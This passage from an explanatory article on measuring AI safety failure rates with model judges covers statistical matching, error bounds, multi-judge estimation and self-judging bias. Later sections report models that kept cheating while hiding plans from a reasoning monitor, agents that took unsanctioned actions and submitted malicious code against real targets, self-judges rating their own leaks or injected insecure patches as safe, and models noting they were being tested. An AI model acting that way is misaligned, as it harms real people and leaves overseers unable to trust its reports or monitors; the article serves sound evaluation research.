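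Correcting the judge separately in many strata requires many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided agents' transcripts into 48 strata by length, type of task and use of tools, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each. The strata that met this requirement covered 21% of the new agents' transcripts with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800. Over that range, the average error of the stratum-by-stratum correction fell from 18.8 points to 7.7. Correcting with labels from a random 12% of the new transcripts gave an error of about 2 points across the whole range.

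A developer who can't afford more labels can decline to report a failure rate, or report only a range. In one example from Ameur and colleagues, the old labels covered 80% of a new agent's transcripts. Allowing any success rate for the remaining 20% gave a range of 44.5% to 64.5% for the overall success rate, which contained the true value of 52.5%. Extending the old correction to the uncovered transcripts gave 43.1%, below the range.

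Some evaluators report a ranking instead of precise levels. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a group of judges that misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones. The paper warns against treating the resulting failure rates as precise. It instead grades each system against a fixed reference, which is expected to absorb part of the judges' common error. This works only to the extent that the errors are the same for all the systems. These judges have a J of 0.46, so flagging 2 points more of one system's safe responses than another's would affect the comparison about as much as 4 extra points of real failures. Ameur and colleagues prove that a shared correction reverses the order of two models exactly when it favours the worse one by more than the true difference between them. Judge scores alone cannot rule this out, so a developer who reports only a ranking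 still needs some human labels from each model.

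## Estimating when no record holds both the judgement and the truth

Every correction and audit so far has needed at least a few responses with both a human label and a judge score. Sometimes no response has both. A developer may have kept last year's labels but deleted the responses, because they contained private data or working instructions for a weapon, so the judge can no longer score them. The same problem often arises when public labels and scores come from different groups. The two datasets then share only some recorded features, such as the topic of each prompt and whether it contained a known attack.

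Suppose the evaluator in the invented example has 500 human labels and 20,000 judge scores, all from the same model and the same mix of prompts, but no response has both. The labels still give a failure rate of about 4% and the scores a flag rate of about 8%. But the scores can no longer make the 4% more precise, because PPI++ uses the judge's scores on the labelled responses to check whether those responses happened to contain extra flags. The only reason left to combine the datasets is to learn how the judge errs, perhaps to correct its scores on another model.

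### Statistical matching

Survey researchers have long had this problem. Kiesl and Rässler (2006), in *How Valid Can Data Fusion Be?*, give the example of household income and spending, which are often recorded in detail only in separate surveys. Ridder and Moffitt (2007), in *The Econometrics of Data Combination*, review the methods economists use.

A common one is statistical matching. For each response with a judge score, the evaluator finds a labelled response with the same features, a "statistical twin", and copies its label across. The result looks like a complete dataset, with a score and a label in every row. But the evaluator picked the twin without looking at the score, so among responses with the same features, the copied label is unrelated to the score. The method therefore assumes conditional independence:

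$$Y \perp S \mid X$$

In an evaluation, this means that among prompts of the same type, the judge has no idea which responses are failures.

Take the earlier version of the invented example in which a fifth of the prompts contained a known attack, with failure rates of 16% on attack prompts and 1% on ordinary ones, and flag rates of 17% and 5.75%. Matching on the type of prompt gives the following:

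| | True value | In the matched data |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 4% | 4% |
| Flag rate | 8% | 8% |
| Share of responses that are flagged failures | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 15% |
| Specificity | 95% | 92% |
| Youden's J | 0.75 | 0.07 |

A useless judge that flagged responses at random, at the same rate for each type of prompt, would produce the same matched data, so matching cannot validate a judge. The covariance between label and score shows what went missing:

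$$\text{Cov}(Y,S) = E\big[\text{Cov}(Y,S\mid X)\big] + \text{Cov}\big(E[Y\mid X],\,E[S\mid X]\big)$$

The first term measures how well the judge tells failures from safe responses to the same type of prompt, and the second measures how well it identifies dangerous prompts. Matching preserves the second term but sets the first to zero. Here the first term is 0.0261 of a total of 0.0288.

The usual quality checks would not reveal the problem. Kiesl and Rässler describe the checks that a German media-research association requires. These compare the distributions of the copied variables, and their relation to the shared features, before and after matching. The matched data above would pass because the failure rate is right for each type of prompt.

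Marella and Pfeffermann say in *Matching information from two independent informative samples* that conditional independence rarely holds in practice. They also show that selective sampling can break it in a sample even if it holds in the population.

A developer who has lost the old responses might instead send the same prompts to the old model again and pair the judge's score for each new response with the old label. But the label describes a different response from the one the judge read. If the model sometimes fails on a prompt and sometimes refuses, the pairs show whether the judge recognises risky prompts, not whether it recognises failures. The approach works only if the model almost always does the same thing on a given prompt.

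### What the separate samples can show

Without the independence assumption, the evaluator can still calculate a range. The share of responses that are both failures and flagged can't exceed either rate, and must be large enough for the two groups to fit within 100%:

$$\max\big(0,\;P(Y=1)+P(S=1)-1\big)\;\le\;P(Y=1,S=1)\;\le\;\min\big(P(Y=1),\,P(S=1)\big)$$

These are the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. If 4% of cases are failures and the judge flags 8%, the overlap can be anywhere from 0% to 4% of cases, so the judge's sensitivity can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Its specificity must be between 91.7% and 95.8%, and its agreement with people between 88% and 96%. A developer could therefore truthfully report at least 88% agreement without comparing any of the judge's verdicts with a human label.

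Knowing the type of prompt does not narrow the range for sensitivity here. The judge flags more responses of each type than fail, so it could have caught every failure. But flags and failures are both rare enough that it could also have caught none. A feature raises the lower bound only if the failure rate and flag rate add up to more than 100% in some group it defines. It reduces the upper bound only if the judge flags fewer responses than fail in some group.

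Suppose instead that 2% of prompts contain an attack that works 90% of the time, and that the judge flags 80% of the responses to them. Then at least 70% of those responses must be both failures and flagged. If 4% of all responses are still failures and the judge still flags 8% of all responses, its sensitivity must be between 35% and 95%. This range would narrow to a single value if the features determined the human label.

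Even strong shared features can leave a wide range of possible correlations between two measurements. In an example from Kiesl and Rässler, a shared variable has a correlation of 0.9 with one measurement and 0.8 with the other, but the correlation between the two measurements could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98. D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2025), in *Linear Regressions with Combined Data*, find that extra variables recorded in both datasets tighten the bounds on regression coefficients. But each new feature also splits the 500 labels into smaller groups, and Kiesl and Rässler warn that the wider bounds may be better when these finer estimates are unreliable.

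### Separable moments and instruments

Some quantities can be estimated without a joint record. Shi and colleagues describe methods for *separable* moments, which are averages that split into one part for each dataset. The judge's average error is separable, because *E*[*S* − *Y*] = *E*[*S*] − *E*[*Y*], or 8% − 4%. Sensitivity isn't separable, because it depends on the product of *Y* and *S* for the same response. The average error alone does little to help correct scores on another model, since it usually changes with the failure rate.

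The other approach Shi and colleagues review is the two-sample instrumental variable. An instrument changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden causes with the outcome. The treatment's effect is the instrument's covariance with the outcome divided by its covariance with the treatment, and each covariance can come from a different sample. Geneticists use inherited variants as instruments and take the two associations from separate published studies.

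To apply this to a judge, the evaluator can treat the human label as the treatment, the judge score as the outcome, and the presence of an attack as the instrument. In the first version of the example, attacks raise the failure rate by 15 points and the flag rate by 11.25 points. The ratio, 0.75, is the judge's J. On ordinary prompts, the flag rate is 5.75% and the failure rate is 1%, so the false-alarm rate is 5.75% − 0.75 × 1% = 5%. The evaluator can therefore recover both error rates even though no response has both a human label and a judge score.

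But this works only if the judge has the same error rates on attack prompts as on ordinary ones. Judges read the prompt and may flag a harmless answer because of its topic, as the SARSteer judge apparently did. If the invented judge had a false-alarm rate of 8% on attack prompts and 5% on the rest, the method would estimate its J as 0.92 and its sensitivity as 97%, when the true sensitivity is 80%. The evaluator could instead use the identity of the model that wrote the answer as the instrument, since the judge doesn't see it, but judges' error rates often differ between the models they judge too.

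### When the human label is wrong

In the examples so far, people's verdicts have counted as the truth. If people also make mistakes, no record holds the truth, however many responses have both a human label and a model score.

Suppose 4% of responses are failures, and annotators catch 90% of them but wrongly flag 1% of safe responses. They will label 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 4.56% of responses as failures. PPI, PPI++ and the calibration function all estimate the average human label, so they converge on 4.56% instead of the true 4%.

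The effect on the judge's apparent accuracy is larger. About 21% of the responses that these annotators call failures are actually safe, so a perfect judge would appear to miss 21% of failures. The invented judge's sensitivity would appear to be 64% instead of 80%, assuming its errors are unrelated to the annotators'. If both make mistakes on the same responses, the judge can look better than it is.

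If experts checked a sample of the annotators' labels, the evaluator could estimate the annotators' error rates and correct for them as for a model judge. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) uses a dataset that has both expert and annotator labels. Experts found 65% of 1,000 items toxic, but the three human annotators flagged only 54%, 63% and 60%. The annotators' accuracy was between 83.6% and 85.7%, only slightly higher than GPT-4's 82.2%.

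### Disagreement about safety labels

Most safety evaluations have no such expert labels, but disagreement between annotators gives some idea of the problem. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had two people label the same 1,050 responses. The annotators agreed on 92.6% of them, but one flagged 161 responses (15.3%) and the other flagged 103 (9.8%). The 95% intervals around these rates do not overlap.

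The model judge flagged 163 responses and agreed with the first annotator more often than the two people agreed with each other. Measured against the first annotator, about 85% of the judge's flags were right. Measured against the second, about 58% were. (The judge flagged only 3.66% of the full collection of 41,944 responses, so the audited sample evidently contained a higher share of harmful ones.)

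Disagreement is greater on difficult cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected labels for prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Its annotators had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *BabelSafe* (2026) asked people to check labels that a language model had assigned. Individual annotators agreed with 88.1% of the labels for simple requests, but only 72.6% for responses written to fall close to the limits of a safety policy. Using more models as annotators doesn't remove the disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of the items in one dataset.

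Not all of this is error, since some responses have no single right label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three sources of variation: people interpret the instructions differently, their attention lapses, and they have to pick one answer when more than one seems reasonable. Suppose a person and a model judge would each accept either "safe" or "unsafe" as the label for a response. If the person picks "safe" in such cases and the judge picks "unsafe", they will appear to disagree although their assessments are the same.

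Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend asking raters for a *response set*, meaning every answer they consider reasonable. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. When they chose a judge the usual way, by its agreement with a single aggregated human label, it performed 34% worse than the one they chose with their own method.

They also define the failure rate differently, counting a response as a failure if at least a set share of raters would label it one. They treat the choice of this share as a policy decision. Suppose all raters would call 2% of responses failures, and 40% of raters would call another 5% failures. If one randomly chosen person labels each response, the average is 4%, and PPI converges on that. But the failure rate is 2% if a failure requires a majority, and 7% if a quarter of raters is enough. An evaluator who collects only one label per response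 can't distinguish this case from one in which all raters agree that the same 4% of responses are failures.

### Several judges and no human labels

If human labels are unreliable or unavailable, an evaluator can try to estimate several judges' error rates from how often they agree. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, for doctors assessing the same patients. It treats the true label as unknown, allows each judge its own error rates, and assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the true label.

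Two copies of the invented judge with independent errors would both flag the same 64% of failures, but only 0.25% of safe responses. Flags that coincide are therefore mostly correct, so the pattern of agreement contains information about the truth. Three yes-or-no judges can return eight combinations of verdicts, and because the frequencies must add up to 100%, only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the failure rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. If the judges' errors are independent and the judges are better than chance, three judges are just enough to estimate all seven.

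Hui and Walter's 1980 method needs only two tests, but it also needs two populations with different rates of disease. An evaluator could use two judges on attack prompts and ordinary prompts. Each group gives three independent numbers, six in all, to estimate two failure rates (one per group) and four error rates (two per judge). The judges' errors must be independent given the truth, and each judge must have the same error rates in both groups.

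Independence is hard to defend for language models, which often learn from similar data. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that one panel of nine judges is worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even a little dependence can spoil the estimate. Suppose three judges have the invented judge's error rates, and their errors are independent except that all three flag the same 2% of safe responses, perhaps harmless discussions of an alarming subject. The method would then estimate a failure rate of 5.7% instead of 4%, because it counts most of the shared false alarms as failures. It would also put each judge's sensitivity at 89%. These estimates reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, so the evaluator would have no sign that they were wrong. Failures that every judge misses lower the estimated failure rate, because they look like safe responses.

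Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, weaken the assumption by requiring the judges' errors to be independent only among items with the same true label and similar recorded features, such as length, difficulty or a numerical summary of the text. For example, if all the judges make more errors on long technical answers, the evaluator can include length and subject among the features. The evaluator can also group judges from the same family. Errors within a group may depend on each other in any way, as long as there are at least three groups.

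Once the method has estimated the error rates, it applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to each judge's verdict on each response. With the correct error rates, the result, *M*, averages 1 over failures and 0 over safe responses. Egami and Shin then combine three judges as

$$H = (M_1M_2 + M_1M_3 + M_2M_3) - 2M_1M_2M_3$$

This also averages 1 over failures and 0 over safe responses, but depends less on the estimated error rates. If slight errors in those rates made each *M* average 1.1 over failures, *H* would average 3 × 1.1² − 2 × 1.1³, or about 0.97.

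In a simulation based on political advertisements, where the judges' errors were independent, the 95% intervals from three judges contained the true value 94.8% of the time. Intervals based on a majority vote contained it 1.8% of the time with the same three judges and only 53.8% with 15. Egami and Shin then tried three real language models on 1,412 complaints about Chinese officials. Without any human labels, their intervals contained the benchmark value 86% of the time, compared with 15% to 57% for intervals calculated by treating one model's labels as the truth. Intervals corrected with 500 expert labels contained it 98% of the time. The intervals made without human labels were too narrow, possibly because the models' errors were not fully independent.

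With four or more judges, the evaluator can partly test the independence assumption. Four judges give 15 independent frequencies for nine unknowns, which leaves six degrees of freedom for checking the model's fit. Egami and Shin warn that passing such a test does not prove independence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between pairs of judges, which replaces the independence assumption with assumptions about the form of that dependence. When independence is in serious doubt, Egami and Shin recommend collecting some expert labels and using the multi-judge estimate as the proxy in a PPI-style correction, which doesn't need independence.

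### What remains without independence

If the judges' errors can depend on each other in any way, their verdicts alone give no information about the failure rate. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove this in one line. Suppose every combination of verdicts is as common among failures as among safe responses. The observed frequencies are then the same whatever the failure rate is. Assuming that failures get at least as many flags as safe responses doesn't help, because that still allows them to get equally many.

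The evaluator therefore has to know something about the judges' accuracy from another source. If a judge's sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity at least *b*, and it flags a share *p* of responses, then

$$\frac{p+b-1}{b}\;\le\;\theta\;\le\;\frac{p}{a}$$

with a minimum of 0% and a maximum of 100%. For the invented judge, minimums of 80% and 95% give a range from 3.2% to 10%. If the evaluator could guarantee only 70% and 93%, the range would be from 1.1% to 11.4%.

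On the toxicity data, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer used three language models and obtained a range of 47% to 74%, after allowing for uncertainty about the models' accuracy. This range contains the experts' figure of 65%. GPT-4, the most accurate model, determined both ends of the range, so adding the other two did not narrow it. The range widened to 31% to 79% when they used only the number of models that had flagged each item. Evaluators who use several judges should therefore record which judge gave which verdict.

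### When comparisons can reveal a judge's bias

Many evaluations ask a judge to choose the better of two answers, and many judges prefer longer or more elaborate ones. A common remedy is to estimate this preference from the comparisons and remove it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the comparisons do not contain the necessary information. In the usual model, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* are

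$$(q_a-q_b) + c\,(x_a-x_b) + \kappa$$

where *q* is an answer's quality, *x* is its elaborateness, *c* is the judge's bias towards elaborate answers, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Adding δ*x* to the quality of every answer and subtracting δ from *c* leaves every prediction unchanged. Elaborate answers might really be better, or the judge might merely like them, and the comparisons fit both explanations equally well. On real judges' verdicts, Xu and colleagues found that 26 times as many comparisons added no information about *c*. The order effect κ is different, because the evaluator can show the same two answers in both orders.

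Software for this model still returns an estimate of *c*, but only because it assumes that quality and elaborateness are unrelated. Correcting for length helped on a dataset designed so that the worse answers looked more attractive, but it made results worse on a set of summaries, where people also tended to prefer the longer ones.

One solution is to check the correction against a few trusted comparisons and apply it only if the corrected verdicts agree with them at least as well as the raw verdicts do. With ten or more trusted comparisons, no harmful correction passed the check in tests on 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of such mistakes is probably below 6%. But even with 40 trusted comparisons, only 59% of the corrections that would have helped passed.

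The other solution is to write the same content in a plain and an elaborate version. Because the two versions are equal in quality, the judge's preference between them reflects only its bias and the order in which it sees them. For a safety judge, the two versions would have to be equally harmful, so an evaluator could add empty phrases to a set of instructions but could not leave out a step. This would measure how much the judge reacts to wording, but the evaluator would still need other evidence to estimate the failure rate.

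## When a model judges its own outputs

A developer can also have a model judge its own responses. Coding agents already review their own changes before anyone merges them. Anthropic had its model Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for cases where Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. The review found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Finding four out of four is weak evidence of high sensitivity, since a reviewer that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

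When a model judges its own outputs, the same gap in its training can cause a failure and keep the model from detecting it. A model that has not learned that two cleaning products are dangerous to mix may recommend mixing them, then judge the answer safe when asked to check it.

Suppose the model in the invented example judges its own responses. It raises few false alarms but misses most of its failures:

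| | Outside judge | Self-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 30% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Youden's J | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Agreement with people | 94.4% | 96.2% |
| Reported failure rate (true rate 4%) | 8% | 2.2% |
| Efficiency factor, random labels | 1.42 | 1.18 |
| Efficiency factor, best split of labels | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The self-judge agrees with people more often than the outside judge does because nearly all responses are safe and it rarely flags a safe one. But it misses 560 of the 800 failures among the 20,000 unlabelled responses, while the outside judge misses 160.

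### Which assumptions survive

Correcting the self-judge with human labels on a random sample still works. In a typical labelled sample of 500 responses, the self-judge flags about 11 and people find 20 failures, so the judge's average error is −1.8 percentage points. Subtracting that error from the judge's estimated failure rate of 2.2% gives 4%. The proof for PPI doesn't assume that the judge is accurate, so it still holds when the judge and the author are the same model. However, the self-judge must score the labelled responses in exactly the same way as the others.

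However, the self-judge saves fewer labels than the outside judge. With PPI++, its standard error is 0.81 points, compared with 0.74 for the outside judge and 0.88 for the human labels alone. Plain PPI reverses the ranking, with 0.87 points for the self-judge and 1.06 for the outside judge, because false alarms raise its standard error so much. A developer who compared the two judges using plain PPI would pick the less informative one.

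The loss is larger when the developer chooses which responses people label, because 70% of the failures are now scattered among the responses the self-judge passed.

An upgrade makes transport doubtful because it replaces both the model that writes the responses and the model that judges them. Suppose the new model fails on 6% of prompts and judges its own responses with a sensitivity of 15% and a specificity of 99.5%. The flag rate then falls from 2.2% to 1.4%, although the failure rate has risen by half. With the old labels, the estimated failure rate is 1.3% using Rogan-Gladen and 3.6% using the surrogate index. Re-scoring the old labelled responses with the new model would not reveal the problem, because the old model wrote them.

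The assumption that judges make independent errors is even harder to defend when one of the judges wrote the responses. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that checks based on agreement fail when models share errors.

### Why a developer might still use a self-judge

A self-judge may have information that an outside judge lacks, such as the files it opened, the commands it ran and the reasoning that led to its answer. A developer can give all of this to an outside judge, but processing a long transcript a second time takes a lot of compute. A follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse the computation already done for the earlier text.

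Cost is a weaker argument for the self-judge when human labels are the main expense. If one label costs as much as 1,000 scores from the outside judge, scoring 20,000 responses costs as much as 20 labels. Those scores make 500 labels worth about 701, compared with about 588 using the self-judge's scores. The outside judge therefore adds the equivalent of about 113 labels for the cost of 20.

The newest model may also be the most capable judge available, but its capability helps less when it judges its own answers. On a yes-or-no question, a model that answers consistently would approve every answer it had given. Because its judgements would never vary, they would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

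### The same action in a different place

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how a model's rating of an action changes when the action appears to be its own. In the baseline format, the action appeared in a user's message in a fresh conversation. In the other two, it appeared in the model's own reply, and the model rated it either in that same reply or in answer to a follow-up question. The study covered ten models on tasks that included writing code and handling email.

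For code correctness, software tests established which patches worked. The researchers then measured the chance that the model rated a random working patch higher than a random failing one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.99 when the model gave its rating in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it rated its own patch in a follow-up, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply.

The fall came mainly from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working ones. In another test, the researchers hid instructions in code comments that led the model to write insecure patches. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared as its own work. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own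 action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

The effect depended on the action appearing in the model's own turn of the conversation, and it was usually strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Just telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

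This is why calibration on a fixed set of examples can miss the bias. When the researchers put another model's patches into the monitor's own turn, the monitor's discrimination stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested the monitor on those patches would expect it to work equally well on patches it wrote itself.

The effect on an estimated failure rate could be large. Suppose the self-judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% on other models' responses, but 30% and 99% on its own. If the true failure rate is 4% in both sets, it flags 2.2% of its own responses. A calibration function learned from the other models' responses turns this into an estimate of 1.7%, and Rogan-Gladen gives −3.8%. More labels on other models' responses would not correct either estimate. The 500 labels have to be on the model's own responses, scored in the format the developer will use.

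Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and did not test long agent runs. They had few cases in which a model took a seriously harmful action without being led into it.

### Justified and unjustified self-preference

Many studies ask instead whether a model chooses its own response over another's. A high rate of self-selection can be justified, since the model may write better responses. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate quality from bias by having three other language models act as "gold" judges. Their DBG score is

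$$\text{DBG} = P(\text{judge picks its own response}) - P(\text{gold judges pick it})$$

For example, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own responses over Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time. The gold judges picked Qwen's responses 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's DBG score was slightly negative. Llama picked Qwen's responses 50.0% of the time, so comparing only the two models would have suggested mild self-preference in Qwen. Small models did much worse against the same Llama model, with a score of 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter one.

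The gold judgements are themselves proxies. On 100 pairs that people also labelled, they agreed with the human choice 74% of the time, and the two sets of labels gave win rates of 66% and 63%. This three-point difference is small, but several of the biases that the score detected in larger models are also small.

An average close to zero can also hide errors in both directions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the bias as

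$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-v)$$

where *a* is the share of comparisons that the model's response deserves to win, *u* is its chance of voting for its own response when that response is worse, and *v* is the same chance when it is better. If *a* is 50%, *u* is 30% and *v* is 70%, the bias is zero although the judge is wrong 30% of the time. Only *u* measures unjustified self-preference.

Even *u* mixes self-preference with lack of ability, because a model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise any wrong answer to it. To separate the two, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge again. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time, which leaves 19 points for self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B voted for wrong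 answers about 35% of the time, whether it or another model had written them.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. Language models again decided which answer was worse on subjective tasks such as summaries and translations, so those results are less certain than those for mathematics and code.

The other 89.6% still matters when estimating a failure rate, because a self-judge that cannot recognise wrong answers to the questions it gets wrong will miss its own failures, whether or not it favours its own work. The difference between favouritism and missing knowledge matters more when choosing a remedy. Hiding who wrote a response cannot give the judge knowledge it lacks, but a different judge might have that knowledge.

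A model that judges its own outputs can be biased for or against them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of responses that two benchmark models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. It measured bias as how often a model chose its own response in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose a designated response in both orders when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own responses by 31 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own by 23. Eight models were significantly biased towards their own responses and nine against them. A developer therefore can't correct for self-preference by assuming that every model is too lenient on itself.

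*Beyond the Surface* found less self-preference in larger models, while Yang and colleagues found no such reduction in more capable models. Their tests differ in the models, the opponents and how they establish quality, so both results may be right.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares how each judge ranks its own answer with how other judges rank that same answer. In one set of tests, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. This included a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, so its win rate alone would not have shown the bias. Revealing who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, although the researchers had expected an increase.

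### Relatives and strangers

A judge closely related to the evaluated model can cause many of the same problems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge's own answers served as the answer key. This counted shared mistakes as correct, so the judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own provider or family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) finds that judges preferred their own model family in panels where no judge scored its own outputs, and presents a correction that doesn't require a gold score for every response.

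A judge from another company may not be much more independent than one from the same company. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors, scoring a judge 1 when it picked the wrong response and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of pairs in RewardBench, a set of responses with trusted preferences, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Across all six frontier judges, the average correlation was 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 between judges from the same company.

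With an average correlation of ρ̄, the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average error rate is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten verdicts from smaller open-weight models, two from each of five models, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was only 0.07.

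Some of the apparent correlation between judges' errors may come from wrong reference labels, because accurate judges will all disagree with a wrong label. If several judges each made independent errors on 5% of pairs, and 3% of the reference labels were wrong, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed their result for the open-weight judges, but those judges were wrong on more than a third of pairs. The same label errors would matter much more for judges that are right over 90% of the time.

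The frontier judges did worse on safety data, with an average accuracy of 71% on 300 pairs and a correlation of 0.60 between their errors. Even a very different kind of judge may share many of the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised "decision model", even when the language models used more computation. Disagreement between the human raters could explain part of that overlap.

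### Training a model against its judge

Developers often train models by rewarding responses that a judge scores highly. This training can change how the judge's scores relate to human labels.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model, which scores responses, in place of people, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The imitated score kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. When they optimised by sampling several responses and keeping the best, the large model's score followed

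$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original and α and β are positive constants. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β. Optimising beyond that point makes the responses worse by the large model's standard, even though the smaller one continues to report improvement. This is evidence about one model standing in for people, so it shows how a proxy can fail rather than how soon a human-labelled evaluation would detect it.

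Suppose that, in the invented example, training against the outside judge continues until the judge flags nothing. In the good case, the model replaces each flagged response with an ordinary passed one, and the failure rate falls from 4% to 0.87%. In the bad case, the model learns to phrase the same harmful answers so that the judge passes them, and the failure rate stays at 4%.

The judge's scores are identical in the two cases, so the surrogate index estimates 0.87% both times. That estimate is right only if training removed the failures instead of disguising them. The judge also does not reduce the number of human labels needed in either case, because a score that never varies cannot help predict the human labels.

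Switching to a second judge for the evaluation helps less than that judge's accuracy suggests. Suppose each judge catches 80% of failures overall, and their misses have a correlation of 0.56. The second judge then misses about 65% of the failures that the training judge missed, so it catches about 35% of them, compared with 80% of all failures.

Training can also damage the extra information that makes self-judgement attractive. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated on coding tasks, but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan. Access to reasoning is most useful when developers have not trained the reasoning to look good.

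### Asking a model what it did

A developer can also use a model's self-report as a proxy for a human label, by asking the model whether it broke a rule or whether a proposed action would be harmful. These questions measure different things, and a model that correctly identifies an action as harmful may still take it.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's finding that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

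The institute later replayed a scenario in which Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. Its October 2026 report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often correctly answered that attacking would be harmful, but this judgement did not prevent it from attacking.

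If the model gives that answer both before runs in which it attacks and before runs in which it doesn't, the answer has no correlation with the human label, and using it as a judge score would not reduce the number of human labels needed. The model's reports about its past actions could still be useful, since the question was about whether an attack would be harmful. To test those reports, an evaluator would need to compare them with a human reading of the logs, including logs from runs in which the model reported nothing wrong.

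Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often stated that they were being tested. Their behavior and self-reports could therefore differ in real use, where they have less reason to treat the situation as a test, and we can't determine from the test-run labels whether they do.

Asking a model to judge its action at the end of the same conversation gives it access to everything it did, but also leaves the action in the model's own turn, where Khullar and colleagues found the largest errors. Copying the full transcript into a new conversation would keep much of the evidence without presenting the action as the model's own turn.

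### Testing the remedies

Having the model judge its outputs in a fresh conversation is the best-supported remedy for self-attribution bias. In the code-correctness test, this kept discrimination at 0.99 on the model's own patches. Reusing a calibration assumes, among other things, that a score means the same thing on the judge's own responses as on fixed examples, and a fresh conversation makes this more nearly true. It does not fill gaps in the model's knowledge, and the medical study suggests that hiding the author's name alone does little.

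If the judge comes from another model family, the developer can keep it fixed while upgrading the evaluated model. Only the responses then change, so the audit with new human labels tests one change instead of two. Using a different family doesn't make errors independent, as the correlations between frontier judges show.

Panels of judges can raise agreement without adding much evidence. On the safety pairs, the three frontier judges from different companies were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Adding the three Gemini judges and five open-weight ones raised the majority vote's accuracy to 71.3%, and the eleven judges were equivalent to about three independent ones. Mixing strong and weak judges therefore increases independence, but not enough to justify a method that assumes judges are independent.

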